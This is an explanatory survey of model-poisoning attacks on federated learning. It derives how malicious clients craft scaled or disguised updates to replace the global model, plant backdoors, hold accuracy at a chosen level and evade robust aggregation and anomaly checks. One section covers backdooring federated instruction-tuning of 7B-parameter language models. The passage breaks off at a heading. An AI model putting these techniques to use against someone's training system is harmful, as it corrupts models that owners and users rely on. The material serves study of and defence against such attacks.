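# Attacks that steer the global model in federated learning

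## Federated learning and what it means to steer it

Federated learning is a method for training one machine-learning model on data that stay on many phones or inside many companies. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for phones whose messages and photographs were too private or too large to upload. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, Google has used it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for personalising Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank for rating the credit of small firms.

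The server never sees the clients' data, so it has to take their changes largely on trust, and a client that sends a false change moves the shared model. In a steering attack, the attacker decides beforehand where the model should end up and chooses false changes to move it there.

### One training round

In each round of training, the server picks some clients, usually at random, and sends them the current model. Each client trains its copy by stochastic gradient descent, adjusting the parameters in small steps that lower the error on a few examples at a time. Clients normally take many steps before reporting back because communication is the main bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with one step per round. The clients then send their changes to the server, which aggregates them, and the next round starts from the result. Training can continue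 after the model is in use, so an attacker who misses one round may get another.

Write w_t for the global model at round t, meaning the full list of the shared model's parameters. Client i turns w_t into a local model, and its update u_i is the local model minus w_t. With N clients in the round and plain averaging at the server,

w_(t+1) = w_t + (η/N) × (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_N).

Here η is the server's learning rate, the fraction of the average change that the server adopts. At η = 1, the new global model is the mean of the local models. McMahan and colleagues give more weight to clients with more data, but the attack papers weight all clients equally, as this formula does.

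The attacker controls m of the N clients. These clients are malicious, and the malicious share is m/N. The rest are honest and follow the training procedure. If all m malicious clients send the same update, the global model moves by ηm/N times that update. To produce a given shift by themselves, they must each send N/(ηm) times that shift. This multiplier is the amplification factor, γ.

Some papers use different notation from this report. McMahan and colleagues use η for the clients' learning rate, not the server's. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, divide by the total number of participants and use m for the number selected in a round, malicious or not.

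A more serious problem is that some papers give the update the wrong sign. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) and *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), both on steering accuracy, define the update as the local model minus the global model and then have the server subtract it. The pseudocode in the *SoK* benchmark has the same contradiction. A server that did this would move the global model away from what its clients had learned. The error probably comes from mixing two conventions. A gradient points toward higher error, so a server that receives gradients should subtract them, but a difference between models already points toward lower error and should be added, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues do. The experiments presumably used the correct sign, since the unattacked models did learn. With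 plain averaging, the model in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* reached about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. But a reader who combines that paper's attack formula with the equation above first needs to reverse the sign of the formula's correction term.

### How the server combines the updates

With plain averaging, a single client can move the mean as far as it likes by sending a large enough update. Researchers have therefore proposed robust aggregation rules, which are designed to limit the effect of malicious updates. The definitions in the table follow the *SoK* benchmark of Zhang and colleagues.

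| Rule | What the server does with the updates |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging (FedAvg) | Takes their mean. |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the median of the clients' values separately for each parameter. |
| Trimmed mean | Drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. |
| Krum | Keeps only the one update with the smallest total squared distance to its N − m − 2 nearest neighbours. |
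| Multi-Krum | Averages the several updates that score best on Krum's measure. |
| Bulyan | Selects a set of updates with Krum, then averages, for each parameter, the values closest to the median. |
| Norm clipping | Shortens every update that exceeds a length limit, then averages. |
| Centred clipping | Starts from the previous round's aggregate, shortens each client's deviation from it to a limit, and adds the average of these deviations. |
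| FLTrust | Trains on a small clean dataset of its own, weights each update by how closely its direction matches the server's, and rescales it to the server's length. |
| Divide-and-conquer (DnC) | Finds the direction in which a random sample of the parameters varies most between clients, discards the updates that lie furthest out along it, and averages the rest. |

Most of these rules require an honest majority, and some have stricter requirements. Krum needs N to exceed 2m + 2, and Bulyan needs N to be at least 4m + 3. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan also require the server to assume a value for m, which it cannot know directly. FLTrust relies on the server's own data instead of an honest majority.

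### Three things an attacker may want

The oldest aim is denial of service, which means lowering the model's accuracy as far as possible. For a classifier with ten classes, the practical minimum is 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. The attacker tries to make the model worse without aiming for any particular final model. A successful attack of this kind tends to be noticed, because people are likely to investigate a model that suddenly stops working.

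A backdoor makes the model commit one error chosen by the attacker without reducing its general accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' examples, an image classifier labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird, or a keyboard completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. They wanted the backdoored model to stay accurate on its main task and to keep the backdoor for many rounds after the attack. This is steering in the full sense, because the attacker prepares a particular model and tries to make the server adopt it.

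The third aim is to control accuracy. The attacker tries to bring the global model down to a chosen accuracy τ and no lower, say 80% for a model that would otherwise reach 90%. Zhang, Yao and colleagues introduced this as a new kind of threat with their Flexible Model Poisoning Attack (FMPA). The idea has been slow to enter the general literature. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey of threats and defences by Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), sorts attacks into four broad classes (targeted, untargeted, inference and reconstruction). An accuracy-control attack fits none of them well because it degrades the whole model, like an untargeted attack, yet has a precise goal.

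The papers give commercial reasons for making a rival's model slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues imagine a company that provides a federated service and secretly holds back a competing one. In *Beyond Denial-of-Service*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) consider online advertising auctions, where bidders rely on models that predict clicks, and suppose that the attacker keeps a competitor's accuracy just under its own. An owner will repair a ruined model but may keep using one that is a few points worse than it could have been, believing it is the best the data allow. Chen and colleagues therefore require that the final accuracy equal τ and that the training curve look like ordinary, somewhat disappointing convergence.

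This scenario is hypothetical, and it assumes that the attacker can get clients into a competitor's system. Chen and colleagues suggest sleeper agents in a rival team during a federated learning contest, and Pan and colleagues point to botnets and to attackers who simulate large numbers of users.

### What each side can see

The three accuracy-control papers make similar assumptions about the attacker. It receives the global model whenever the server sends it to a malicious client, and it has the malicious clients' data. It can make those clients send anything and can change its approach from round to round. It does not see the honest clients' data or updates. Zhang, Yao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues also assume that it does not know the aggregation rule. A client ordinarily does not know N or η either, so an attacker that needs γ may have to estimate it by trial. All three papers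 assume that the attacker controls a fairly large share of the clients, 10% by default in Pan and colleagues and 20% in the other two.

Random client selection weakens the attacker's position. If the server picks only some clients each round, the attacker can see and act on the global model only in rounds that include one of its clients.

The server sees the updates but not the data or the training that produced them. Many systems also hide individual updates from the server, because these can leak information about a client's data. They use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this helps the attacker, since the server can neither spot an odd update nor trace it to its sender. Secure aggregation also rules out medians and similar robust rules in their ordinary form, because they have to compare individual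 updates.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues add that the server does not know what accuracy the model would have reached without interference, and conclude that it would find the attack hard, if not impossible, to notice. This conclusion depends partly on their leaving out defences that give the server a clean dataset, which they say violates the privacy principle of federated learning. A server with its own test data can at least measure the model's accuracy, though it still needs some reason to expect higher accuracy.

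### Two meanings of "target"

The averaging formula operates on parameters, so the attacker's clients can only send lists of numbers that shift w_t. The attack therefore needs a target model w*, which is a particular setting of all the parameters. The target accuracy τ, however, is a single percentage. A model's accuracy is easy to measure by running the model on test examples and counting the correct answers, but no formula converts a chosen accuracy into the parameters of a model that has it.

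One reason is that an enormous number of different models can have the same accuracy. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images, so accuracy on it can take only 10,001 values. The smallest network that McMahan and colleagues trained on MNIST has 199,210 parameters, each of which can vary almost continuously. Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters without changing the function the network computes.

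Accuracy also does not change evenly along the way from one model to another. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images, starting from different random parameters. The two ended with nearly equal loss (the error measure that training minimises), but the model halfway between them was far worse than either. When both started from the same random parameters, the halfway model was better than either. Federated averaging works because all clients in a round start from the same parameters. Moving the global model halfway to w* therefore does not necessarily cause half the accuracy loss the attacker intends.

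So the attacker has to find a suitable w* by search and measurement. Zhang, Yao and colleagues predict the next honest global model and retrain it to make mistakes until its accuracy on the malicious clients' data falls to τ. In their FedSA attack, Pan and colleagues stop a training run early and use the unfinished model as the target. For other accuracies they shift the destination by adjusting a constant, C, but they give no rule for choosing the C that produces a given accuracy. Chen and colleagues attack a variant of federated learning in which clients send rankings of the network's connections instead of parameter changes. They take the first global ranking to reach τ as their target and replace it whenever a later one comes closer to τ.

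The literature does not always distinguish a target parameter vector from a target accuracy. Pan and colleagues at one point call their target parameter vector a "target accuracy". Chen and colleagues describe the error that FedSA corrects as a gap in accuracy, although Pan and colleagues define it as the difference between two parameter vectors. The distinction matters because a theorem that the global model converges to w* guarantees an accuracy of τ only if w* has that accuracy on the owner's test data, which the attacker does not have.

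To compare precision across papers, this report uses the control error, which is the absolute gap, in percentage points, between the target accuracy τ and the accuracy reached. Pan and colleagues instead report the gap as a percentage of the target. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, they aimed for 60% and got 59.76%. They list this as a difference of 0.40%, while the control error is 0.24 points. When they aimed for 10%, they got 10.83%, which they list as a difference of 8.30%, while the control error is 0.83 points.

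### An example with one parameter

A model with a single parameter w is enough to show how the attacks move the global model. Let N = 10, m = 1 and η = 1, and let each honest client send the update 0.1 × (1 − w). Honest training then settles at w = 1, where the updates vanish. If all ten clients are honest, the distance to 1 shrinks by a tenth each round, so a model that starts at 0 stands at about 0.65 after ten rounds. (A server that subtracted the updates would take it to −0.1, then −0.21, and on without limit.)

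Now the tenth client is malicious, and the attacker wants w = 0. With u for the malicious update, the round becomes

w_(t+1) = w_t + 0.09 × (1 − w_t) + 0.1 × u.

If the malicious client sends u = 0, the model still reaches 1, but more slowly, and is at 0.61 after ten rounds. The amplification factor is 10, so the client has to send ten times any shift it wants to add.

The example includes a target model but doesn't measure accuracy, and it applies only to plain averaging. Its nine honest clients all send the same number, so a median would ignore the tenth client completely. Real honest updates differ, which gives an attacker some room to influence the median. The example does show how honest clients counteract an attack. At w = 0, the nine honest clients push the model back up by 0.09 in every round, so an attacker who has brought it there must keep offsetting that push to hold it there.

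## Replacing the global model in a single round

Under plain averaging, a single malicious client can set the global model to almost any parameters in one round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this model replacement and used it to insert backdoors.

### Deriving the malicious update

Suppose the attacker controls one client in the round, has received w_t and has prepared a target model w*. It wants the server's formula to produce w_(t+1) = w*. Solving the formula for the malicious client's update u gives

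u = (N/η) × (w* − w_t) − (the sum of the honest updates).

An attacker who knows N and η can compute the first term. It cannot compute the second, because it does not see the honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues leave the second term out, so the client sends just (N/η) × (w* − w_t). Averaging multiplies this by η/N, which undoes the scaling, and the new global model is

w_(t+1) = w* + (η/N) × (the sum of the honest updates).

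The model differs from the target by exactly the honest clients' contribution to that round. An attacker with m clients in the round gets the same result if each of them sends γ × (w* − w_t), where γ is the amplification factor.

The attack works best on a model that has almost converged, because the honest updates then nearly cancel. When they do, the global model ends up close to the one the attacker intended, even if the individual updates are large. Early in training, all clients are still learning the same things, such as frequent words and common shapes, so their updates share a direction and don't cancel. Later, the updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, so they point in different directions and sum to nearly zero. This is close to what convergence means under plain averaging, since a large average honest update would keep changing the model.

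Even then the cancellation is only approximate, because the server picks a different handful of clients each round and their data differ. In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) varied how unevenly the data were spread. With more uneven data, backdoors succeeded less often on average and the results varied more between runs. This is only indirect evidence about replacement, because half the clients in each round were malicious and the researchers attributed the effect to local overfitting that drowns out the backdoor, not to honest updates that fail to cancel. They also found that a better-timed attack could recover much of the lost effectiveness.

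In the one-parameter example, if the malicious client sends −10 after honest training has converged at w = 1, the model moves to exactly 0. If the model were still at 0.5, the client would send −5 and the model would move to 0.045, because the nine honest clients would add 0.045 in the same round.

If the malicious client then sends nothing, honest training closes 9% of the remaining gap each round. Just under half of the original gap is closed after seven rounds, and 53% after eight. After 25 rounds the model is back above 0.9.

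A backdoor can last much longer than this. In the example, w = 0 is a bad model for the honest clients' data, so their training pushes w back up. But a backdoored model is about as accurate on those data as the model it replaced, so honest training tends to change it little. If the example had a second parameter that the honest data did not affect, a shift in that parameter would never fade. An attacker who wants to hold accuracy at a chosen lower level must replace the model repeatedly, because a less accurate model does worse on the honest clients' data and their training corrects it.

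### The original experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested replacement on images and on text. The image task was CIFAR-10, spread unevenly over 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The text task was next-word prediction on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with each user as a client and 100 taking part in each round. The malicious client scaled its update by 100 in both tasks. In this report's notation, the image task has N = 10 and η = 0.1, and the text task has N = 100 and η close to 1.

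The attack aimed to make the model label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. One malicious client attacked in one round, and the experiment ran for another 95 rounds. Backdoor accuracy immediately rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not fall. A client that trained on the same false examples but did not scale its update failed to insert the backdoor.

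The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, probably because green cars look more like the honest clients' own pictures. Among the text backdoors, those with a common trigger sentence or a rare final word faded fastest, though even a poor one stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, make up 94% of the text model's parameters. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data, so honest training rarely changes the embeddings of words in a rare sentence.

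On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy dropped after the attack and then rose again without another attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which produces a backdoored model very close to the current global model. Most other models nearby lack the backdoor, so the first honest updates remove it. But the replacement has also moved the global model in the backdoor's direction, and further training often leads to another model that has it.

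As the derivation predicts, backdoors inserted in the very early rounds of a 10,000-round text experiment disappeared quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to stay for a long time. The scaling factor did not have to be exact. Smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not ruin the model. One update could also insert ten text backdoors, each at least 90% accurate, while reducing main-task accuracy by less than one point, although the norm of the update grew with each backdoor.

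An attacker with more clients gets selected more often. On CIFAR-10, replacement with 1% of the clients did as well as unscaled poisoning with 20%. On the text task, about eight of the 83,293 clients were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Unscaled poisoning needed far more, though the paper gives two different figures: 400 clients in its introduction and 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in its results.

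The image experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. Only the malicious clients had pictures with the backdoor feature, and the paper notes that the model forgets the backdoor faster when honest clients have similar pictures. The experiment also tested each backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs.

### One client, with and without a disguise

A scaled update is much larger than an honest one, so a server that can see individual updates may notice it. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem for an attacker with a more modest goal. The attacker controls one client and wants the global model to classify one chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The picture comes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. In the main experiment, ten clients with similar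 data all take part in every round, and the malicious client attacks each time.

The client trains a model on the false label and multiplies the resulting update by ten, the number of clients. Bhagoji and colleagues call this boosting. It is the same scaling as in model replacement, but the client repeats it from the start of training instead of waiting for convergence. After three rounds, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence and still classified other pictures well. Without boosting, adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture to the client's training data had no effect.

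Bhagoji and colleagues then asked whether a server could spot the update, using two measures that standard federated learning does not include:

- **Validation accuracy.** The server adds one client's update to the global model and tests the result on clean data. It flags the update if this model is much less accurate than one built from everybody else's updates. The experiments allowed a gap of 10 percentage points.
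- **Update statistics.** The server measures how far the update lies from each of the others and compares this range of distances with the range among the other clients.

The plain attack failed on both measures. The malicious client's model never came within 10 points of the global model's accuracy. The client's update also changed fewer parameters than an honest update. Its distances from the honest updates shrank from round to round, while the distances among honest updates stayed about the same.

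The disguised attack puts both measures into the client's training objective. The client minimises

λ × (loss on the chosen picture) + (loss on its own correctly labelled data) + ρ × (distance from the last average honest update).

The second term keeps the client's model accurate, and the third keeps its update close to normal. The constants λ and ρ set the balance between the terms, and the client boosts only the part of the update that serves the false label. It can work out the honest clients' last average update from successive global models because it knows its own contribution. With this objective the attack still succeeded, and the update passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. Its distances from the other updates were now close to the distances between honest clients' updates.

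A further version alternates some training steps for the false label with more steps for the disguise. Its accuracy stayed close to the global model's, and its distances overlapped with the honest ones throughout. The disguise slowed the attack. The global model's confidence in the false label was 0.17 in round 2, against 0.63 for the plain attack, and 0.88 by round 4, against 0.99.

No server rejected any updates in these experiments. Bhagoji and colleagues only checked afterwards which updates would have passed, and they set no numerical limit for the distances. Their data were also evenly spread, which makes an odd update easier to detect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the accuracy check much less useful with uneven data. Over 100 rounds on a CIFAR-10 model that was already 91% accurate, 28 of 100 honest clients submitted at least one model that was no better than random guessing. A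 server that rejected such models would have discarded many honest updates.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues disguise the malicious update with their own method, constrain-and-scale, in which the client's training objective includes a penalty for looking abnormal and the whole update is then scaled. They also showed that several clients can split the attack between them. Five malicious clients out of 100 in a round could keep their updates at normal length and still reach 50% backdoor accuracy.

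Bhagoji and colleagues also tried using earlier rounds to estimate the honest updates, which model replacement leaves out. Subtracting the estimate from the finished malicious update, as the exact formula prescribes, made the attack less successful and disturbed the global model's convergence. A likely reason is that an accurate subtraction also cancels what the honest clients learned in that round, which matters while the model is still training. Starting the malicious training from the point the honest clients would probably reach worked better. It raised confidence in round 2 from 0.63 to 0.82 for the plain attack and from 0.17 to 0.47 for the alternating attack.

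Each group criticised the other's method. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that replacement does not work before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that boosting has to continue in every round, changes the label of only one picture and fails on large networks. Both criticisms have some merit on persistence. Early replacements faded quickly, and when Bhagoji and colleagues used 100 clients with random selection, the false label was missing after some of the rounds in which only honest clients took part.

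### What later work found about scaling

Later experiments confirm that the attack succeeds because of the scaling. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, repeated the single-round attack on four image datasets with eight trigger patterns. With a scaling factor of 100, average backdoor accuracy was about 99% or higher on every dataset, compared with below 3% without scaling.

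A large scaling factor does not always leave the model intact. In another experiment by the same researchers, eight attackers with different backdoors each replaced the model once, ten rounds apart. Each replacement succeeded, but each backdoor had nearly vanished by the time of the next replacement. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the final model's accuracy on its main task was 0.5%, the same as random guessing.

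One large update works much less well against other aggregation rules than against plain averaging. In *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a single-round replacement in which all the malicious clients, a tenth of the total, took part together. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output) was 99.4% under plain averaging, 49.8% under the median, 0.8% under the trimmed mean and 0.0% under norm clipping, the most direct defense against scaling. The rate was 75.8% under Krum because the scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum favors updates that are close to others. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, all four alternatives to plain averaging kept the rate below 1%.

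Clipping slows the attack but does not necessarily stop it. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) clipped updates in all their experiments in *Neurotoxin* and let one malicious client take part at regular intervals. The ordinary backdoor attack needed 40 rounds of participation to reach 100% accuracy on all its text triggers, whereas unclipped replacement had needed one.

### How long a backdoor lasts

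Zhang, Panda and colleagues also introduced the usual measure of a backdoor's durability, its lifespan, which is the number of rounds that backdoor accuracy stays above a threshold, normally 50%, after the attacker leaves. Honest training changes a few parameters a lot and most very little, so their attack puts the backdoor into the parameters that honest clients hardly change, much like the second parameter added to the example above. In most cases the backdoor lasted two to five times as long.

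Two papers report backdoors that last far longer. *SPA* (2025) describes an attack that ties the backdoor to features the model already uses for the target class, so that honest training reinforces it. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests its attack against FLAME, a defence that filters and clips updates and adds noise. But these attackers took part for 100 rounds or more, so their results are weak evidence of how long a backdoor lasts after a single replacement.

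| Work | Length of the attack | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 1 round | A poor text backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1 round | Accuracy approached 0% within 100 rounds on three datasets but was nearly 70% on CIFAR-10. |
| Zhang, Panda and colleagues | At least 40 rounds of participation | On next-word prediction, accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds with the ordinary attack and after 67 with theirs. |
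| *SPA* | A window of 100 rounds | Accuracy stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds. |
| Dao and colleagues, text tasks | 200 rounds | Accuracy stayed above 95% for the remaining 200 rounds. |
| *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability* | The first 400 rounds | Accuracy remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds. |

On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues saw the same dip and recovery that Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw in 2018. The other three datasets showed no recovery, so CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to how long a single-round backdoor normally lasts, even though it is a standard test in the field.

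Dao and colleagues found that a low server learning rate, η = 0.1, slows down a repeated attack but makes the backdoor last longer, while a high rate speeds up both learning and forgetting. They recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise. The one-parameter example shows the same tradeoff. At η = 0.1, the malicious client has to send −100 instead of −10, but honest training then needs about 77 rounds instead of eight to recover half the gap. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran their image experiment at η = 0.1, which probably helped the backdoors survive.

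Some of the durability results depend on generous assumptions. Dao and colleagues report that the method of Zhang, Panda and colleagues loses much of its advantage when the malicious clients have different data, because each then picks different parameters to change. They also say that the original experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same dataset. *DOPA* (2025) reports success close to 100% over 2,000 rounds with one malicious client under several defences, but it counts rounds of training, not rounds since the attacker left.

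*STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of surveillance systems, compares sparse attacks with continuous ones. Under plain averaging, the sparse attacks lowered accuracy on clean data by 1.66% on average and the continuous ones by 7.51%, so the sparse attacks were harder to notice. Honest training alone did not remove the sparse attacks' backdoors.

### Chosen behaviour in federated language models

Companies can also use federated learning to fine-tune a large language model on private instructions and answers. The clients usually train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leave the rest of the model frozen. The averaging formula still applies, with w_t as the adapter's parameters. Much less is known about attacks in this setting. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence, calls the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning underexplored.

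Most of the earlier evidence comes from small models. Zhang, Panda and colleagues included GPT-2 (120 million parameters) among their ten tasks. Dao and colleagues used repeated replacement on a next-word predictor and on ALBERT, a compact language model they trained to judge the sentiment of tweets. Both models kept their backdoors until the experiment ended, though ALBERT lost more than three points of accuracy on ordinary inputs when the attack began.

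*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tests an attack in which every client is honest. The attacker plants false examples in public or crowd-sourced data, and clients unknowingly train on them. In the experiments, ten clients fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B on question answering for 100 rounds. When 10% of all the training data carried the backdoor, the models gave the attacker's chosen output for 93% to more than 99% of questions containing the trigger. With 2%, the rate was still above 70%, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

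Model replacement depends on clients' updates canceling out when averaged, whereas this attack uses a part of the updates that does not cancel. The updates differ in most respects, but the false examples push those of all the affected clients in the same direction. Averaging preserves this shared part, so no client has to scale its update, and each update looks normal.

The attacker has to reach many clients instead. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when one client in ten had poisoned data, and more than 60% of the time when four in ten did. Zhao and colleagues call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but in their own measurements, Krum and FreqFed (which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates) kept the success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. Both defences failed once the affected clients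 were in the majority.

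## Replacing the model every round to set its accuracy

The Flexible Model Poisoning Attack (FMPA) of Zhang, Yao and colleagues replaces the global model in every round, so honest training has no time to undo the damage. The attacker predicts the next honest global model, makes a less accurate copy of it, and computes the update that should make the server's average equal that copy.

The forecast accounts for the honest clients' updates, which plain replacement ignores. A model held below the accuracy it would reach without the attack has not converged, so the honest updates keep pulling it in a common direction.

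### Forecasting the next global model

The attacker receives the global model in every round, so it has a series of past values for each parameter. FMPA extends each series by one round with double exponential smoothing, a forecasting method from the middle of the 20th century. The attacker chooses a constant α between 0 and 1 and keeps two running averages, s and r:

s_t = α × w_t + (1 − α) × s_(t−1)

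r_t = α × s_t + (1 − α) × r_(t−1)

The forecast, written ŵ, is

ŵ_(t+1) = ((2 − α) × s_t − r_t) / (1 − α).

When a parameter rises steadily, s lags behind it because s still includes older, lower values. Since r is an average of s, it lags twice as far. The gap between s and r therefore shows both the parameter's current value and how fast it is changing. AIXCAPE's *Brown’s Double Exponential Smoothing* gives the forecast as a level, 2s − r, plus a trend, α(s − r)/(1 − α). Adding the two gives FMPA's formula. If a parameter changes at a constant rate, the forecast soon becomes almost exact. The attacker only has to store two lists of numbers, each with one entry per model parameter.

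In the one-parameter example, honest training from w = 0 takes the model to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 in the first three rounds. With α = 0.7, the forecast for the fourth round is 0.349, and the true value is 0.344. An attacker who assumed the model would stay at 0.271 would be off by 0.073, about 14 times the forecast's error.

Zhang and colleagues compared the forecast with two simpler reference points: the latest global model and the average of the models that the malicious clients train honestly on their own data. The latest global model always gave poor results. The average had no advantage when there were few malicious clients, while the forecast consistently worked well. They ran this comparison only for denial of service, so it doesn't show how much the forecast improves the precision of accuracy control.

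They also say that they were the first to use such a forecast in an attack, and that earlier work had used it to detect malicious clients. That detection method, FLDetector, forecasts each client's update instead of the global model, according to *How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024). But in 2018, Bhagoji and colleagues had already estimated honest updates from past rounds. *MPAF* (2022), a paper on attacks with fake clients, then described a simple "history attack", which assumes that the next honest change will resemble the last one and pushes the model in the opposite direction. The assumption is reasonable near convergence, when consecutive changes differ little.

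*ACE* (2024), a later attack on methods for scoring each client's contribution, uses FLDetector's mathematics to forecast the next global update from the previous one and an estimate of the loss function's curvature between the last two global models. This can capture a change of direction that a straight-line forecast would miss, but it takes more computation.

### Preparing a model with the chosen accuracy

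The attacker pools the malicious clients' data and splits them into a training set and a validation set. It starts from the forecast and changes the parameters by gradient descent to minimise

λ × (size of the change) + max(0, p_right − p_wrong),

taking the second term over the training examples. Here p_right is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and p_wrong is the highest probability that it gives to any other class. The second term reaches zero as soon as a wrong class draws level, so the attacker gains nothing by making the model more confident in its mistakes. The first term keeps the model close to the forecast, and the constant λ sets the balance.

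Many earlier attacks fix the direction of the perturbation in advance and search only for its size. In the Min-Max attack, as the *SoK* benchmark describes it, the attacker starts from the average honest update and moves along a preset direction as far as possible without exceeding the largest distance between two honest updates. FMPA uses gradient descent to find the direction as well.

After each small batch of training, the attacker measures the model's accuracy on the validation set and stops once the accuracy is at or below τ. The resulting model is the target w* for that round. In the next round, the attacker makes a new forecast and prepares a new target.

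The attacker's validation set limits how precisely it can set the model's accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points when measured on 1,000 random examples and 0.4 points on 10,000. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an attacker that controls a fifth of the clients, with data spread evenly, has about 10,000 images to divide between its two sets. More data of the same kind would not help if the malicious clients' examples differed systematically from the owner's test data.

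Early in training, the forecast is usually less accurate than τ. In that case, the attacker stops after the first batch, and the malicious clients contribute almost normally. The global model's accuracy therefore rises much as it would without an attack until it reaches τ, after which the attacker has to hold it down.

### Solving for the malicious update

Let h be the average update that the malicious clients would send if they were honest. The attacker can compute h by training on their data. Zhang and colleagues write down the averaging formula twice, once with the malicious clients sending h and once with each of them sending u. The other clients' updates are the same in both versions, so they cancel in the difference:

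(attacked model) − (honest model) = (ηm/N) × (u − h).

The attacker wants the attacked model to equal w*. Solving for u gives

u = h + γ × (w* − honest model),

where γ is the amplification factor. The attacker does not know the honest model for the coming round, so it uses the forecast in its place:

u = h + γ × (w* − ŵ_(t+1)).

The published formula has the forecast minus the prepared model in the last term, because of the sign error described earlier.

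Putting u back into the averaging formula shows what an imperfect forecast does:

w_(t+1) = w* + (honest model − ŵ_(t+1)).

Under plain averaging, an error in the forecast causes an error of the same size in the global model. If the forecast for a parameter is 0.01 too low, that parameter ends up 0.01 too high. The scaling does not magnify the error, because averaging undoes the scaling. With plain replacement, the error is the honest clients' whole contribution, whereas with FMPA it is only the part of that contribution that the forecast missed.

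Rearranging the same equation gives

w_(t+1) = honest model + (w* − ŵ_(t+1)).

The attacker finds a change that lowers the forecast model's accuracy to τ, and the server then applies this change to the real model. A poor forecast therefore spoils the attack only to the extent that the change affects the two models differently. This may be why a rather crude forecasting method is good enough. It also means the size of the forecast error does not determine the control error, since equally large errors in different parameters can affect accuracy very differently.

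### Holding the model in place

In the one-parameter example, suppose that the model is at w = 0 and the attacker wants to keep it there. If all ten clients were honest, each would send 0.1 and the model would move to 0.1. With a correct forecast, the malicious client sends

u = 0.1 + 10 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.9.

This offsets the honest clients' push of 0.09 and keeps the model at 0. The next round starts from the same position, so the client has to send −0.9 again, and so on for as long as the attack lasts. This is nine times the size of an honest update and has the opposite sign. (With the published sign, the client would send 1.1 and the model would jump to 0.2.)

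In this example, the forecast would not stay correct, because the smoothing formula uses the global models that the attacker received, which the attack has already altered. After the model has stayed at 0 for many rounds, the formula predicts 0 again, although honest training would give 0.1. The attacker then sees nothing to correct and sends an honest update, and the model rises to 0.1. With α = 0.7, a value from one of the paper's experiments, the model eventually settles at about 0.09 instead of 0. With α above roughly 0.83, it swings more and more widely.

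Zhang and colleagues write that an ideal reference model should approximate the result of the round without an attack, but they do not discuss how the attack distorts the data behind their forecast. The attacker could find the offset by testing each new global model on its validation set, but the formula for u has no term to correct an error left over from the previous round. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of FMPA's inventors, added such feedback in *Fine-Grained Poisoning Framework Against Federated Learning*. They treat accuracy control as reducing the distance between the current global model and a target, and report an average "6.5x higher attack accuracy" than earlier work.

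FMPA also depends on the malicious clients taking part regularly. In the example, a single round without the malicious client moves the model from 0 to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues found that random client selection weakened every attack they tested, including their own, but they tested this only for denial of service.

### Precision at the cost of a disguise

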